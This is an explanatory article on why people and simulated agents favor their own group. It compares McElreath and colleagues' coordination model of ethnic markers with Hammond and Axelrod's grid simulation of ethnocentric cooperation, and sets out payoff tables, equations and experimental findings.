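# Why agents favor their own group: avoiding miscoordination or supporting cooperation in dilemmas

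## Ethnocentrism and the two explanations of it

Ethnocentrism is the habit of treating others better or worse according to whether they belong to one's own group. A grain trader, for example, might deal mostly with people who share her accent. She may do so because those deals go smoothly, since she and her buyers measure a sack the same way and mean the same week by "after the harvest." Or she may be doing favors for her own group, giving them credit and news of prices that she keeps from outsiders. Counting her deals would not show which explanation is right, and social scientists have built a theory on each.

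The sociologist Ludwig Gumplowicz was using the word "ethnocentrism" in print by 1879, and William Graham Sumner made it widely known with *Folkways* in 1906. Sumner used it for an attitude, the conviction that "one's own group is the center of everything", as quoted in EBSCO's *Ethnocentrism in American history*. Modelers need something narrower that they can count, so they mostly study in-group favoritism, which means choosing, trusting or helping members of one's own group (the in-group) more than other people (the out-group). It need not involve hostility. In *Evolutionary models of in-group favoritism*, Masuda and Fu (2015) list ethnocentrism, in-group bias, tag-based cooperation and parochial altruism as other names for it, and define it as cooperating more strongly with insiders. That definition fits the theory about cooperation in dilemmas better than the one about avoiding miscoordination,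 since a trader can prefer to deal with her own group without doing its members any favors.

To favor insiders, an agent has to recognize them by a marker, an observable trait such as an accent, a style of dress or, in a computer simulation, a color (simulation papers say "tag"). Even children use accents this way. In *Bilingual and monolingual children prefer native-accented speakers*, monolingual children chose the speaker with a native accent 71 percent of the time and bilingual children 77 percent, where chance would give 50. For *The Effect of Perceived Regional Accents on Individual Economic Behavior*, researchers in Germany gave adults from Thuringia only a recording of their opponent. Whether the opponent had a Thuringian or a Bavarian accent affected whether the listener chose to compete or to cooperate.

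Experimenters can also create a minimal group by giving people an arbitrary label, so that the members have no past together and nothing to fight over. People favor their own group even then, and *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* reports that the finding holds across cultures and among young children as well as students. This is a little hard for both theories to explain, because an arbitrary label doesn't predict how a person does business or record help given or received. Either theory has to add that people bring to the laboratory a habit they formed in places where markers did carry such information.

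### Four behaviors under one word

The trader's favoritism could take any of four forms. She may choose insiders as partners, walking past an outsider's stall to reach an insider's. She may expect more of insiders, for instance that they will pay on time or understand an order the way she meant it. She may help them at her own expense, say by lending at a loss. Or she may harm outsiders, perhaps by going to some trouble to ruin a rival's reputation. The first two can be wholly selfish, but helping insiders at her own expense cannot be, at least in the short term.

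Experiments often fail to separate these two explanations. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) sorts the common experimental games by whether they measure preferences (how much a player cares about the other's welfare) or beliefs (what the player thinks the other will do). In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the recipient must accept the division. The divider has no response to predict, so a larger gift to an insider shows a willingness to pay for that person's benefit. The trust game mixes preferences and beliefs. An investor sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back, so a larger investment in an insider may reflect kindness or an expectation about what the insider will return.

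In the classic minimal-group task, people divide points between other participants whom they know only by code number and group. In principle, this also removes expectations. But the people dividing the points cannot keep any, so they give up nothing by favoring their own group. The task is therefore good evidence that people favor their group, but poor evidence that they would give something up to help it.

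Harm is harder to isolate, because in many settings one group's gain is the other's loss. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, for example, which is played by two groups of three, each contribution gives one unit to every member of the contributor's group and takes one unit from every member of the other. A later version adds a second pool, which gives insiders the same unit without affecting outsiders. Anyone who still contributes to the first pool is choosing to harm outsiders, out of malice or a wish to come out ahead. *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* likewise distinguishes the preference for helping fellow members from hostility to everyone else, and treats the belief that both are inevitable as a misperception.

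### Three games

Whether agents benefit from favoring insiders, and whether they can trust a marker, depends on the payoffs of their interaction, which game theorists write as a table. In the tables that follow, each number is the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the partner faces the same table.

In a prisoner's dilemma, refusing to help always pays the individual more, though both do better if both help. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) writes the game with a benefit *b* that goes to the partner and a smaller cost *c* that the helper pays. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1:

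| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2 | −1 |
| **Refuse** | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, a player earns 1 more by refusing than by helping, yet two helpers earn 2 each and two refusers earn nothing. Here a player does gain by misleading the partner, because she earns 3 more if he helps. She will therefore promise help whatever she intends to do, and a sensible partner learns nothing from the promise. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, letting one player in each pair send a written statement of intent before both chose. Of 90 messages, 71 announced cooperation, but only about one in ten of the senders who announced it then cooperated.

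A pure coordination game has no such temptation. Each player does best by matching the other, and it makes no difference which action they match on. A convention is one of several workable ways of acting that pays best when one's partner follows it too, like measuring grain by the sack or by the basket. Let any deal pay 1, and a deal between people with the same convention pay 0.5 more:

| | Partner uses sacks | Partner uses baskets |
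|---|---|---|
| **Use sacks** | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Use baskets** | 1 | 1.5 |

A player who announces sacks and then brings baskets loses 0.5 herself. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of two colleagues who want to eat together, one of whom says which restaurant she is going to. Her message is self-signaling, because she wants him to believe it only if it is true. It is also self-committing, because if he believes it, it is in her interest to go there. A promise to help in the prisoner's dilemma has neither property, because the player who makes it wants to be believed whether or not she intends to help, and she does better by not helping.

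The stag hunt is also a coordination game, but one of its two matching outcomes is better for both players and risky to aim for. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch rabbits alone. Farrell and Rabin use these payoffs, from an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9 | 0 |
| **Hunt rabbits** | 8 | 7 |

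If *p* is the chance that the partner hunts stag, the average payoff is 9*p* for hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, for hunting rabbits. Stag is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 7/8. That is a lot of trust to place in a stranger, so a marker that raised *p* for insiders could change a player's choice.

In the stag hunt, a player who plans to hunt stag wants her partner to know it. A player who plans to hunt rabbits also wants her partner to believe she will hunt stag, because she gets 8 instead of 7 if the partner goes after the stag. Aumann concluded that saying "stag" conveys no information, since both kinds of player would say it.

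People are more trusting and more honest than that. In Charness's stag hunts, one of which used these payoffs multiplied by ten, 95 percent of senders announced the better action, and 94 percent of those senders took it. Without messages, players took it 29 to 40 percent of the time. The temptation to mislead still matters, though. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared two stag hunts in which both players could send messages. Players could gain from a false message in one game but not in the other. By Charness's account, when both players had announced the better action, they chose it 50 percent of the time in the first game and 96 percent of the time in the second.

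The printed payoffs may also differ from the ones people act on. Farrell and Rabin remark that subjects playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if it were a coordination game, wanting to cooperate if the other player does but not otherwise. Suppose each player gets satisfaction worth 2 points when both help. The payoff in the top left cell of the first table then rises from 2 to 4, while refusing a helper still earns 3 points, so the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. An experimenter who finds more cooperation with insiders in a prisoner's dilemma therefore cannot be sure which game the subjects thought they were playing.

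### The two accounts

On the coordination account, in-group favoritism exists because markers predict conventions. People who deal with others like themselves run into miscoordination (the loss when two partners follow different conventions) less often. The main source for this account is *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (McElreath, Boyd and Richerson, 2003), which models people who play the pure coordination game and copy whoever does well. If 90 percent of the people with the grain trader's accent use sacks as she does, and 10 percent of the others do, a deal with an insider is worth 1.45 on average and a deal with an outsider 1.05. She therefore gains by favoring insiders, whether or not she feels kindly toward them.

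According to the cooperation account, favoritism exists because agents use markers to direct costly help to insiders and withhold it from outsiders. The group benefits from help that no member would find worth giving to everyone. The main source is *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (Hammond and Axelrod, 2006), which simulated agents playing a prisoner's dilemma with the same three-to-one ratio of benefit to cost. It found that helping only one's own color could spread.

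McElreath and colleagues think that markers alone cannot sustain help that lowers the helper's own payoff, because markers can mislead. If a marker attracts help, someone who wears it and never helps gains the 3 without giving up the 1. Once anything weakens the link between wearing the marker and helping, these cheaters multiply and the helpers disappear. In a coordination game, by contrast, someone who fakes an accent only ends up among people whose conventions she does not follow. The cooperation account therefore has to include something besides the marker that keeps helpers in contact with other helpers. Masuda and Fu's review of the models is consistent with this, concluding that in theory in-group favoritism does not easily arise on its own but can evolve under some conditions.

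The two accounts are closer than this suggests. McElreath and colleagues accept that people often cooperate within their ethnic group, and they attribute this to punishment. Where neighbors punish anyone who breaks the local rule, people do best by following it, and a rule of helping fellow members becomes another convention that a marker can signal. The coordination account can therefore also explain why a trader gives credit to her own people at a cost to herself, so a single observation of such help does not refute it.

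Other explanations are also possible. For example, the grain trader may simply know more people who talk the way she does. Fafchamps, in *Ethnicity and Networks in African Trade*, uses a model to show that networks of acquaintance can produce ethnic concentration among traders similar to that produced by statistical discrimination (judging people by their group's average). In survey data from Benin, Malawi and Madagascar, he found no evidence that suppliers trust members of a particular ethnic group more easily, but networks had a strong effect on trust.

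### Why a preference evolved and what moves people now

Both accounts explain why favoritism exists, but not what goes on in the trader's head. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* calls explanations of why a behavior exists ultimate and explanations of how it works proximate, and warns that writers on the evolution of cooperation have confused the two. "Evolution" here includes culture as well as genes, since a habit can spread because people copy their successful neighbors.

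The trader need not know what advantage sustains her preference. *Persistent Parochialism* observes that members of ethnic trading networks seldom mention the economic benefits and instead talk about religious faith, ethnic purity or personal loyalty. We can't infer the origin of the preference from these stated motives. Warmth toward a familiar accent could have spread because it steered people to partners with matching conventions, and making sacrifices to help insiders could have spread among people who felt no warmth and merely expected a favor back.

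Dictator game results provide only indirect evidence about the two explanations. If players give more to insiders, they put more weight on insiders' welfare, at least in the experiment, but the result doesn't show how they came to do so. Evidence about beliefs also needs careful interpretation. One of the two leading psychological theories that Everett and colleagues describe attributes favoritism to the expectation that insiders will reciprocate. Although this theory concerns expectations, it fits the cooperation explanation rather than the coordination one, because players expect insiders to help them.

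Findings about present motives are relevant to a model that assumes those motives. The coordination model assumes that people prefer to interact with those who share their marker, and that they learn markers and norms together. McElreath and colleagues say the process is unlikely to work otherwise. If people learned their accent from one set of neighbors and their way of doing business from another, that would undermine the model, even if traders strongly preferred to deal with their own group.

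## The coordination model: markers as signals of shared norms

McElreath and colleagues model a population in which accents and business habits can start out unrelated. They examine whether accents will come to predict habits if people simply copy their successful neighbors. The population consists of several large groups. In each period, everyone plays the pure coordination game with one other member of their group, earning 1 + δ if the two behave alike and 1 if they do not, where δ (delta) is the value of a match. The grain trader's payoffs of 1.5 and 1 correspond to a δ of 0.5.

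In the model, people cannot see how a partner will behave before they interact. McElreath and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that societies have many norms, that some come up only a few times in a lifetime, and that people hold many of them unconsciously. A newcomer to a village who asks about the local rules will probably still make mistakes.

Visible markers can signal norms that are harder to observe. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Coordination and norms*, a teaching text, gives the example of neckties at academic conferences. A male economist is likely to wear one, and a male anthropologist is very unlikely to. The tie itself does nothing, but it is a clue to a larger set of habits.

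The model has two behaviors and two markers, each labeled 1 and 0, which makes four kinds of people. Four things happen to them:

1. They meet and play. With probability *e* a person meets a random member of her group, and otherwise she meets someone with her own marker. So *e* = 1 means random meeting, and *e* = 0 means that people only ever meet their own kind.
2. They imitate the successful. A combination of behavior and marker that earns more than the group's average gains followers, and one that earns less loses them.
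3. A fraction *m* of each group leaves, and migrants from neighboring groups take their places.
4. Some people pick up their marker from one person and their behavior from another. The paper calls this recombination, and *r* sets how strong it is.

### Three equations

In a group, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of people with behavior 1 and behavior 0, and *q*₁ is the share with marker 1. The covariance *D* measures how strongly marker and behavior are associated. It is the share of people who have both marker 1 and behavior 1, minus the share who would have both if the traits were unrelated (*p*₁ times *q*₁). When *D* is zero, knowing a person's marker doesn't help predict her behavior.

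Imitation changes the share with behavior 1 by

Δ*p*₁ = δ*U*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *e*)*R*²]

where *U* is the variance of the behavior, *p*₁*p*₀, and *R* is the correlation between marker and behavior. (*R* is *D* divided by √(*UV*), where *V* is the variance of the marker, so it runs from −1 to 1.)

The more common behavior spreads because people who follow it match more often. If 55 percent of a group use sacks and accents carry no information, imitation raises that share by about 1 percentage point in one period (0.5 × 0.2475 × 0.1 = 0.012). The term in square brackets shows how markers can preserve a minority behavior. If accents predict behavior perfectly (*R*² = 1) and people meet only others with their own accent (*e* = 0), the term is zero. The few basket users then deal only with one another, match every time, and have no reason to switch.

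The share with marker 1 changes, as long as *D* is small, by approximately

Δ*q*₁ ≈ 2δ*D*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)(1 − *e*/2)

A marker has no payoff of its own, but it spreads because people copy it along with successful behavior. This happens even when people meet at random, but twice as fast when they always meet others with the same marker, since the last factor rises from 1/2 to 1.

Both effects of markers depend on *D*, so something has to create a covariance in the first place. In this model migration does it. For small *m*,

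Δ*D* ≈ *m*[*D*′ − *D* + (*p*₁′ − *p*₁)(*q*₁′ − *q*₁)]

where the primes denote averages in the neighboring groups that send migrants. The product at the end is the important part. If the newcomers differ from the residents in both behavior and marker, their arrival links the two traits, even if neither population had any link between them before.

### The mixing example

McElreath and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. In one group, 90 percent of people have marker 1 and 90 percent have behavior 1. In the other group both figures are 10 percent. Within each group the traits are unrelated, so in the first group 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent have both. Now merge the two groups completely. With 100 people in each, these are the counts, which Efferson and Lalive, in *the evolution of ethnic markers in the lab*, present as colored circles and triangles:

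| | First group | Second group | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marker 1, behavior 1** | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| **Marker 1, behavior 0** | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| **Marker 0, behavior 1** | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| **Marker 0, behavior 0** | 1 | 81 | 82 |

After the merger, 164 of the 200 people, or 82 percent, carry a matching pair (1 with 1, or 0 with 0).

The merger made markers useful for predicting behavior, even though the share of people with a matching pair was 82 percent both before and after. In the first group, 81 of the 90 people with marker 1 had behavior 1, as did 9 of the 10 people with marker 0. Both shares are 90 percent, so knowing someone's marker didn't help predict their behavior. In the merged population, 82 percent of the people with marker 1 have behavior 1, compared with only 18 percent of the rest. The covariance between marker and behavior rises from 0 to 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, and the correlation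 from 0 to 0.64.

If marker 1 is the grain trader's accent and behavior 1 is using sacks, a deal with someone who shares her accent is now worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 1.41 to her on average, compared with 1.09 for a deal with someone who doesn't.

Complete mixing, however, leaves each convention with a share of exactly one half, so neither has an advantage, and there are no longer two groups with different customs. Marked groups can form only if migration is slow enough for imitation to keep the conventions apart while migrants continue to create covariance.

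### When marked groups form

McElreath and colleagues could not solve the full set of equations, so they ran them on a computer. In one run, two groups start out nearly alike. Behavior 1 is found in 55 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second, and marker 0 in 80 percent of the first and 70 percent of the second. Migration replaces 2.5 percent of each group per period.

At first the covariance is tiny. Migration creates about 0.025 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00025 in a period, compared with a largest possible value of 0.25. But imitation pushes the first group toward behavior 1 and the second toward behavior 0, so each new batch of migrants differs more from the residents and creates more covariance. As covariance grows, each marker spreads faster alongside its local behavior, which makes the migrants still more distinctive. The second group ends up mostly with marker 1, although only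 30 percent of its members had it at the start.

Markers can fail to signal conventions in two ways. If migration is too heavy, or if the same behavior is common everywhere at the start, one convention takes over and leaves no difference for markers to signal. If recombination is too strong, or people meet at random too often, the groups keep their different conventions but no marker becomes associated with them. The simulations never produced lasting differences in markers without lasting differences in behavior. So on this account, a marker should not last unless it signals a difference in convention.

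In the simulations, groups became marked more often when there were six of them than when there were two. Two groups with random starting points can easily begin with the same majority behavior, but all six are less likely to.

With ten groups in a ring, the correlation between marker and behavior was strongest at the boundaries between culture areas and close to zero deep inside them. This follows from the third equation. In the interior, migrants come from neighboring groups that talk and behave like the residents, so the product term is near zero. Almost everyone there has the same accent and the same habits, and the few people with the other accent are no more likely than anyone else to have the other habits. At a boundary, the product term is larger because newcomers differ from residents in both accent and habits.

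Geography matters more at the beginning than later. When people meet only their own kind and there is no recombination, the two groups can mix in space until they are identical in composition, while marker and behavior stay tightly linked. Two ethnic groups then live side by side. This arrangement is stable only when *e* and *r* are very small, although it can take a long time to break down at somewhat larger values.

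McElreath and colleagues found that groups still regularly became marked when one convention had a higher payoff than the other. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* (Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez, 2020) reports a different result. Its agents play the same game, but their markers never change, and they repeat actions that gave them more than they aspired to instead of copying others. When the conventions were equally good, markers came to guide behavior only if aspirations were above the payoff for a mismatch but less than halfway from there to the payoff for a match. When one convention had a higher payoff, everyone adopted it and ignored markers.

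The two results are compatible, because Ozaita and colleagues tested unequal conventions in a single population that began at random. In the 2003 model, a group that has settled on the worse convention tends to keep it, since the first person to switch would fail to coordinate with nearly everyone. Even so, the comparison suggests that marking depends a good deal on how people learn and on whether groups have spent time apart.

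Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2022), in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms: an experiment*, gave 360 people blue or yellow virtual hats and had them play a coordination game for 75 rounds in groups of 10 or 20, with no migration between groups. Nearly every group settled on one action for everybody and disregarded the hats, even when three quarters of the meetings were between people with the same color hat. This is evidence against the idea that any visible label will divide a population into camps with their own customs. The result doesn't contradict the 2003 model, because in that model an isolated group has no source of covariance between markers and norms.

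The equations in the 2003 model by McElreath and colleagues leave out chance, which could produce some covariance between markers and norms in small groups. Nathan Rollins's agent-based version of the model needs groups of at least 1,000 agents to reproduce the published results accurately. The model is therefore a better guide to large populations than to a village or a laboratory session.

### From a correlation to a preference

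So far *e* has been fixed, and people may meet their own kind without preferring to. McElreath and colleagues argue that natural selection, or a similar process acting on cultural rules about whom to deal with, would push *e* toward zero where possible.

The merged population shows why. For the 82 percent of people with a matching pair, the expected payoff is 1.41 with a partner who has the same marker and 1.25 with a random one. The other 18 percent can expect only 1.09 from a partner with the same marker, so they would do better with partners who have the other marker. Across the whole population, always meeting partners with the same marker gives an average payoff of about 1.35, or 0.10 more than random meeting. In general, the gain under the model's payoffs is 2δ*UR*². It is never negative, and it is zero only when markers carry no information or everyone already behaves alike.

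People drawn to their own kind therefore earn more on average, and others copy them (or they leave more children). The correlation has then produced in-group favoritism. Selection also favors a lower *r*, because people who take their accent and habits from the same person are less likely to end up among the 18 percent. McElreath and colleagues add that other demands on learning and social life may limit how far either number can fall.

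Efferson and Lalive found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment. They put people in pairs of five-person groups, with migration between the two groups in each pair. Players chose a behavior and a shape (circle or triangle), and could ask to play with someone who had the same shape. When players kept the shapes they had chosen, shape and behavior became linked within groups, and more players asked for partners with their own shape. Neither happened when the experimenters reassigned the shapes at random.

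The argument better explains why a mild preference for one's own kind would strengthen and last than how it would begin. The gain from the preference depends on the square of the correlation, so it is tiny while the correlation is small. In the run that started with a covariance of 0.00025, always meeting one's own kind would at first have raised the average payoff by less than a millionth. Yet in the simulations, markers become established only if *e* is already fairly low. McElreath and colleagues hold *e* constant within each simulation and argue separately about how it evolves, so they do not show the preference growing from nothing.

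McElreath and colleagues acknowledge that *e* can also reflect whom people are able or free to meet, so the first inclination might not be a preference. A trader whose neighbors and cousins all share her accent has a low *e* however she feels about other accents, as in Fafchamps's explanation based on networks of acquaintance.

### Selfish carriers of a marker

Pierre van den Berghe (1981) and Daniel Nettle and Robin Dunbar (1997) proposed that ethnic markers exist to direct altruism toward fellow group members. McElreath and colleagues reject this. They write that altruism can evolve only if some cue lets altruists interact with one another often enough to receive a disproportionate share of the help. Kinship and a partner's past behavior are such cues. The biologists William Hamilton and Alan Grafen had already argued that arbitrary markers, which seem to be another such cue, were unlikely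 to be important.

The prisoner's dilemma from the first table, where help gives the recipient 3 and takes 1 from the helper, shows the difficulty. Suppose a share *h* of the people with a certain accent help others who have it, and the rest never help. On average, a helper earns 3*h* − 1 and a cheater with the same accent earns 3*h*. If 90 percent help, the helper earns 1.7 and the cheater 2.7, and the cheater stays ahead by 1 whatever *h* is. People who imitate the successful will therefore copy the cheaters until nobody helps.

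If a basket user in the merged market fakes the sack users' accent and deals with people who share it, she matches 18 percent of the time and earns 1.09 per deal. She would have earned 1.41 with the accent usual among basket users, so the deception lowers her earnings by 0.32 per deal. The people she deceives also earn less.

In both games, some people learn their accent from one person and their conduct from another, and this recombination weakens the link between accent and conduct. In the coordination game, people with mismatched accents and conduct get lower payoffs, so imitation removes the mismatches and restores the link. In the dilemma, people who have the helpers' accent but don't help get the highest payoff, so imitation spreads that combination and destroys what is left of the link.

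The calculation for the dilemma assumes that a helper is no more likely than a cheater to meet other helpers, but Hammond and Axelrod's simulations drop that assumption by placing offspring next to their parents. Punishment can also change the payoffs so that cheating is no longer the better choice.

Some coordination games give players a reason to signal falsely. The games that McElreath and colleagues consider do not, because a player does worse when her partner follows a different convention from hers, even if one convention is better than the other. But in Aumann's stag hunt, a player who hunts rabbits gains if her partner hunts the stag, so she would benefit from a marker that falsely signaled "stag." The argument that markers will be honest is therefore strong for conventions such as weights and measures, but weaker for ventures that depend on trust.

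### Predictions about minds and maps

McElreath and colleagues predict that people in marked communities will prefer to interact with those who share their marker, at least when the interaction requires coordination. They also predict that these people will learn norms and markers jointly and keep the two together for much of their lives.

Three more predictions concern where markers appear:

1. Ethnic differences should be stronger at boundaries than deep inside a group's territory. McElreath and colleagues suggest testing this on a large group with many different neighbors, such as the Kikuyu of Kenya, or on small groups of migrants who have split off from a larger people. If the migrants are more strongly marked than the people they left, contact with others probably made them so.
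2. Boundaries between markers should coincide with boundaries between norms, for example on inheritance, raising children or dividing household work. Other parts of a culture may be distributed differently.
3. The traits that differed most to begin with should become markers first. A test would need two peoples who once lived apart and whose migrants have since lived in contact, so that the source populations show roughly what the original differences were.

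The preference for one's own kind is the least useful of the five predictions as a test, because the model already assumes it and other accounts of favoritism also predict it. The qualification about coordination is more informative. It implies that the trader may care about accent when she agrees on measures, but much less when no convention is at stake.

### Contact, competence and harm

McElreath, who helped develop the model, later criticized models of this kind for imposing contact between groups from outside and giving people nothing to gain by it (Bunce and McElreath 2017, *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*). In nearly all the societies that ethnographers and historians have described, people deal with other groups at least partly by choice. The grain trader, for example, might find that only outsiders sell salt. In the merged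 market an insider is worth 0.32 more to her than an outsider, so an outsider would be the better partner if the salt brought her an extra gain of more than 0.32. The model therefore supports preferring insiders only when other things are equal.

The model also assumes that each person behaves the same way with everybody. But a trader who knows both systems could bring sacks to one customer and baskets to the next. Bunce (2021) found that such cross-cultural competence is common at an ethnic boundary in the Amazon, and notes that most theories of cultural change ignore it. A trader with that skill could still use accents to decide which convention to follow. But she would lose little by dealing with outsiders, so the pressure to prefer her own group would be weaker.

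Finally, the model does not allow for deliberate harm to outsiders. A mismatch lowers both players' payoffs by δ, but a player cannot use this to spite her partner, because she cannot see his convention beforehand and follows her own with everybody. Nor can she make a sacrifice to help him, because a match raises both their payoffs. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural variation* (2024) suggests that among hostile groups, a clear marker can protect people from accidental attack by their own side. That explains why people in a conflict would mark themselves, but not why the conflict exists. The trader in the 2003 model walks past an outsider's stall because she expects a less convenient deal there, and she has no reason to want the stall to fail.

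## The cooperation model: helping one's own color and no one else

In arguing against marker-based altruism, McElreath and colleagues assume that cheaters meet helpers as often as helpers meet each other. This assumption fails in the simulation in Hammond and Axelrod's (2006) *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, because agents interact only with their neighbors and offspring settle next to their parents.

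The simulated world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Its edges wrap around, so an agent in the last column has a neighbor in the first, and every cell has exactly four neighbors. Each agent inherits one of four colors, a rule for meeting its own color and a rule for meeting any other color. A rule is simply to help or to refuse, which makes four strategies. Kaznatcheev (2010), in *The Cognitive Cost of Ethnocentrism*, uses these names for them:

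| Strategy | Toward its own color | Toward other colors |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | helps | refuses |
| Humanitarian | helps | helps |
| Selfish | refuses | refuses |
| Traitorous | refuses | helps |

The grid starts empty and a run lasts 2,000 periods. Four things happen in each period:

1. One immigrant with random traits arrives in a random empty cell.
2. Every agent begins with a 12 percent chance of reproducing, and each pair of neighbors plays a prisoner's dilemma. Helping lowers an agent's own chance by 1 percentage point and raises its neighbor's by 3.
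3. In random order, each agent gets one chance to reproduce. A child needs an empty cell next to its parent, and without one there is no birth. The child copies its parent's color and both rules, but each of the three has a 0.5 percent chance of mutating.
4. Each agent has a 10 percent chance of dying, which frees its cell.

Agents have no memory, so they cannot return favors or punish anyone. A selfish agent can share the color of the helpers around it because color and rules mutate separately. Only one immigrant in four arrives with the ethnocentric strategy, so nothing in the setup favors it.

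At the end of ten runs, about 76 percent of agents were ethnocentric, 13 percent humanitarian, 9 percent selfish and 2 percent traitorous. Agents helped in 74 percent of their choices. Ethnocentric agents refuse to help anyone of another color, so helping was this common only because most neighbors shared a color.

The result holds under a range of settings. In the standard runs, 89 percent of agents were ethnocentric or humanitarian. That share stayed at 83 percent or more when Hammond and Axelrod halved or doubled the width of the grid or the rates of immigration, mutation and death. Agents helped in 78 percent of their choices when there were two colors instead of four, and in 69 percent when they misread color a tenth of the time. Even a grid that began full of selfish agents, with no immigrants, reached 77 percent.

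### Neighborhoods and colors tested separately

Hammond and Axelrod also ran the model with parts of it removed. In one version there is no grid, and agents meet anyone in the population. In another, agents cannot see color and have to treat everybody alike. These are the percentages of choices in which agents helped:

| | Random partners | Neighbors only | Neighbors only, help costs 2 | Half of meetings random |
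|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colors hidden** | 4.6 | 75.3 | 14.0 | 44.4 |
| **Colors visible** | 14.5 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 57.5 |

The first column is consistent with McElreath and colleagues. When partners are random, visible colors produce little help, and ethnocentrics make up less than a fifth of the population, below the quarter expected if strategy did not affect reproduction.

In the second column, neighborhoods produce all of the cooperation, and agents help no more when they can see color. Favoritism takes over the population in this case, but it replaces humanitarians who were cooperating just as much. Seeing color makes a difference in the last two columns, where helpers lose more points or agents often meet strangers. When helping takes 2 points from the helper instead of 1, cooperation nearly disappears if colors are hidden, but agents still cooperate in a majority of choices if colors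 are visible.

The grid limits whom agents meet and keeps children beside their parents. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, separated these effects by letting agents play with their neighbors but placing each child in a random cell. Cooperation then failed to emerge, with or without visible colors. When children stayed close, cooperation emerged both with and without visible colors, and the two cases looked much alike for about 300 periods.

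By then the grid was full and clusters of different agents had begun to collide. In the runs without colors, cooperation then declined unless helping took very little from the helper. When help gave the recipient twice what the helper lost, cooperation with and without colors differed by more than 40 percent. When it gave four times as much, the difference was less than 10 percent. Kaznatcheev and Shultz conclude that colors maintain cooperation but do not create it.

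### What happens to cheaters

Hammond and Axelrod accept that cheaters do well at first. Suppose one child in a region of blue ethnocentrics mutates to become selfish but stays blue. All four of its neighbors help it, so its chance of reproducing is 12 + 4 × 3 = 24 percent. A blue helper with four helpful neighbors has a chance of 12 + 4 × (3 − 1) = 20 percent, which falls to 17 percent if one of those neighbors is replaced by the cheater.

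The cheater therefore has more children than anyone nearby. But its children are selfish too, and they settle next to it. As this patch of selfish agents grows, the agents inside it have only selfish neighbors, and their chance of reproducing falls back to 12 percent.

Suppose red ethnocentrics live beside this selfish blue patch. On a straight border, each agent has three neighbors on its own side and one on the other. A red agent has a 12 + 3 × 2 = 18 percent chance of reproducing, against 12 percent for a blue one, so red children are more likely to fill any cell that falls vacant. The red region therefore grows and the blue one shrinks. Hammond and Axelrod describe this as a difference between generations, in which a cheater has more children than a helper in the same region, but helpers on average have more grandchildren.

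In this account nobody detects cheaters. Blue helpers keep helping blue cheaters, and red agents refuse all blue agents, honest or not. Competition between colors keeps cheating in check, so the check works only while more than one color survives. *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags* (Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen, 2004), which studies a close variant of the model, also says that selfishness stays under control because no color takes over completely.

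The border calculation also helps explain when colors matter. Each cell below gives the chances of reproducing, in percent, for two agents of different colors who face each other across a straight border:

| Agents at the border | Help costs 1 | Help costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethnocentric and selfish** | 18 and 12 | 15 and 12 |
| **Humanitarian and selfish** | 17 and 15 | 13 and 15 |
| **Ethnocentric and humanitarian** | 21 and 17 | 18 and 13 |

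When helping takes 1 unit from the helper, humanitarians can hold their ground against selfish neighbors even while helping them. When it takes 2, they lose ground. If colors are hidden, every helper has to be a humanitarian, which is why doubling the helper's loss reduces helping so much in that version of the model.

In general, humanitarians win this border only if the cost of helping is less than half the benefit, while ethnocentrics win whenever the cost is less than the benefit. In the simulations, helpers made up at least half of the population until the cost reached 47 percent of the benefit when colors were hidden, and 78 percent when they were visible. The 47 percent figure is closer to the calculated 50 percent than one should expect, because borders in the simulations are ragged and mutants keep appearing. Hammond and Axelrod warn that no approximation based on pairs of neighbors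 is adequate for this model.

### Why humanitarians lose

An ethnocentric agent next to humanitarians of another color receives their help and gives none back. Kaznatcheev calls this explanation of ethnocentrics' success the direct hypothesis, and contrasts it with the idea that they succeed because they are better at suppressing selfish agents.

Runs that leave out one strategy support the direct hypothesis. Without ethnocentrics, the grid ends up with an average of 1,368 humanitarians, 150 traitors and 115 selfish agents. Without humanitarians, the averages are 1,395 ethnocentrics, 139 selfish agents and 32 traitors. Humanitarians thus cope with selfish agents about as well as ethnocentrics do, at least at the standard cost, but they cannot cope with ethnocentrics.

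Before the grid fills up, most agents meet only their own kind, so humanitarians and ethnocentrics behave identically. Either strategy can take an early lead, depending on which immigrants happen to arrive first. In a set of 50 runs, humanitarians led early in 16, ethnocentrics led early in 16, and the other 18 were close. By the end, ethnocentrics dominated in all 50 runs.

Kaznatcheev tested how strong the ethnocentrics' advantage is by lowering the chance of reproducing for ethnocentrics and traitors, who need to tell colors apart. Agents start with a 10 percent chance, and each act of help adds 2.5 percentage points to the recipient's chance and takes 1 from the helper's. Humanitarians came out ahead when the reduction for telling colors apart reached between 0.4 and 0.45 points, less than half of what an agent loses by helping one neighbor once.

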